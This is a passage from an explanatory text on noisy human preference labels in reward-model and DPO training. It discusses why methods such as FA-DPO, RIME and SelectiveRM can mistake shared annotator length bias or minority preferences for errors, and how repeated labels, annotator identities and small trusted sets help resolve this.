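One theorem for FA-DPO proves that training recovers the true preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other proves that the flip model converges quickly if the preferences are correct. Neither shows that alternating between training the preference model and the flip model will get both right when the initial estimates are wrong.

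Each method relies on an assumption to decide between the explanations. RIME relies on the patterns that a model learns first, FA-DPO assumes that flips follow a simple function of its six features, and SelectiveRM relies on agreement among similar texts. These assumptions can work well when errors are scattered. But if many labelers favor longer texts, the wrong pattern may be easy to learn and common among similar texts.

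The same ambiguity threatens minority preferences, such as those of the users in the earlier example who want a one-line answer. Removing their labels would raise measured agreement but make the model worse for them.

### What extra information can settle it

Repeated labels on the same pair show whether a surprising label was a one-off. If nine other annotators all choose the opposite output, the label was probably a slip or an unusual opinion. Asking the same person again helps to distinguish the two. But in the length example, seven or eight out of ten annotators would choose the long answer on average, which would look like a real preference.

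Knowing which annotator gave each label helps when annotators differ in how biased they are. Suppose annotator k's choices depend on the reward gap plus λ_k times the difference in length, where λ_k is that annotator's bias. Comparing annotators who judged similar pairs shows whose λ_k is larger, but not how much bias they all share, because adding 1 to every λ_k and subtracting 1 from the reward's own weight on length leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. To work out the shared bias, the developer has to know at least one annotator's λ_k, for instance by finding someone known to ignore length.

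A small trusted set provides such a reference point. If careful experts judged 20 pairs of the second kind, they would favour the short correct answer about 5 times if the original labels reflected real preferences, and nearly 20 times if correctness is what matters. Twenty pairs are therefore enough to choose between these explanations. But the trusted set has to include enough pairs of this kind. In the example, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about 20 of them. If such pairs made up only 1% of the data, the developer would need about 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, or would have to suspect in advance that length was affecting the labels and select pairs accordingly. The experts must also judge by the standard the developer wants the model to follow, since experts who like long answers would repeat the error.

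Li and colleagues tested a different kind of extra information, knowledge of which pairs are prone to error. On the Walker robot with similarity noise, they ranked pairs by how alike the clips were and removed the most similar ones before applying RIME. When they knew the flip rate, they removed that share of pairs and got consistently better results than with RIME alone. Without knowing the rate, they kept only the least similar half, which improved results at flip rates of 30% and 40%. They call knowing the type of noise a strict assumption, and the test covers only one robot and one type of noise.

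Outside information also helped in two studies described earlier. Wang's simulations used a reference policy trained on clean scores, and Yeh and Li's comparison used the votes of outside reward models. But neither result shows that such information can correct a bias most annotators share, because Wang's noise did not depend on the outputs and outside reward models may have the same bias toward longer outputs as the annotators.
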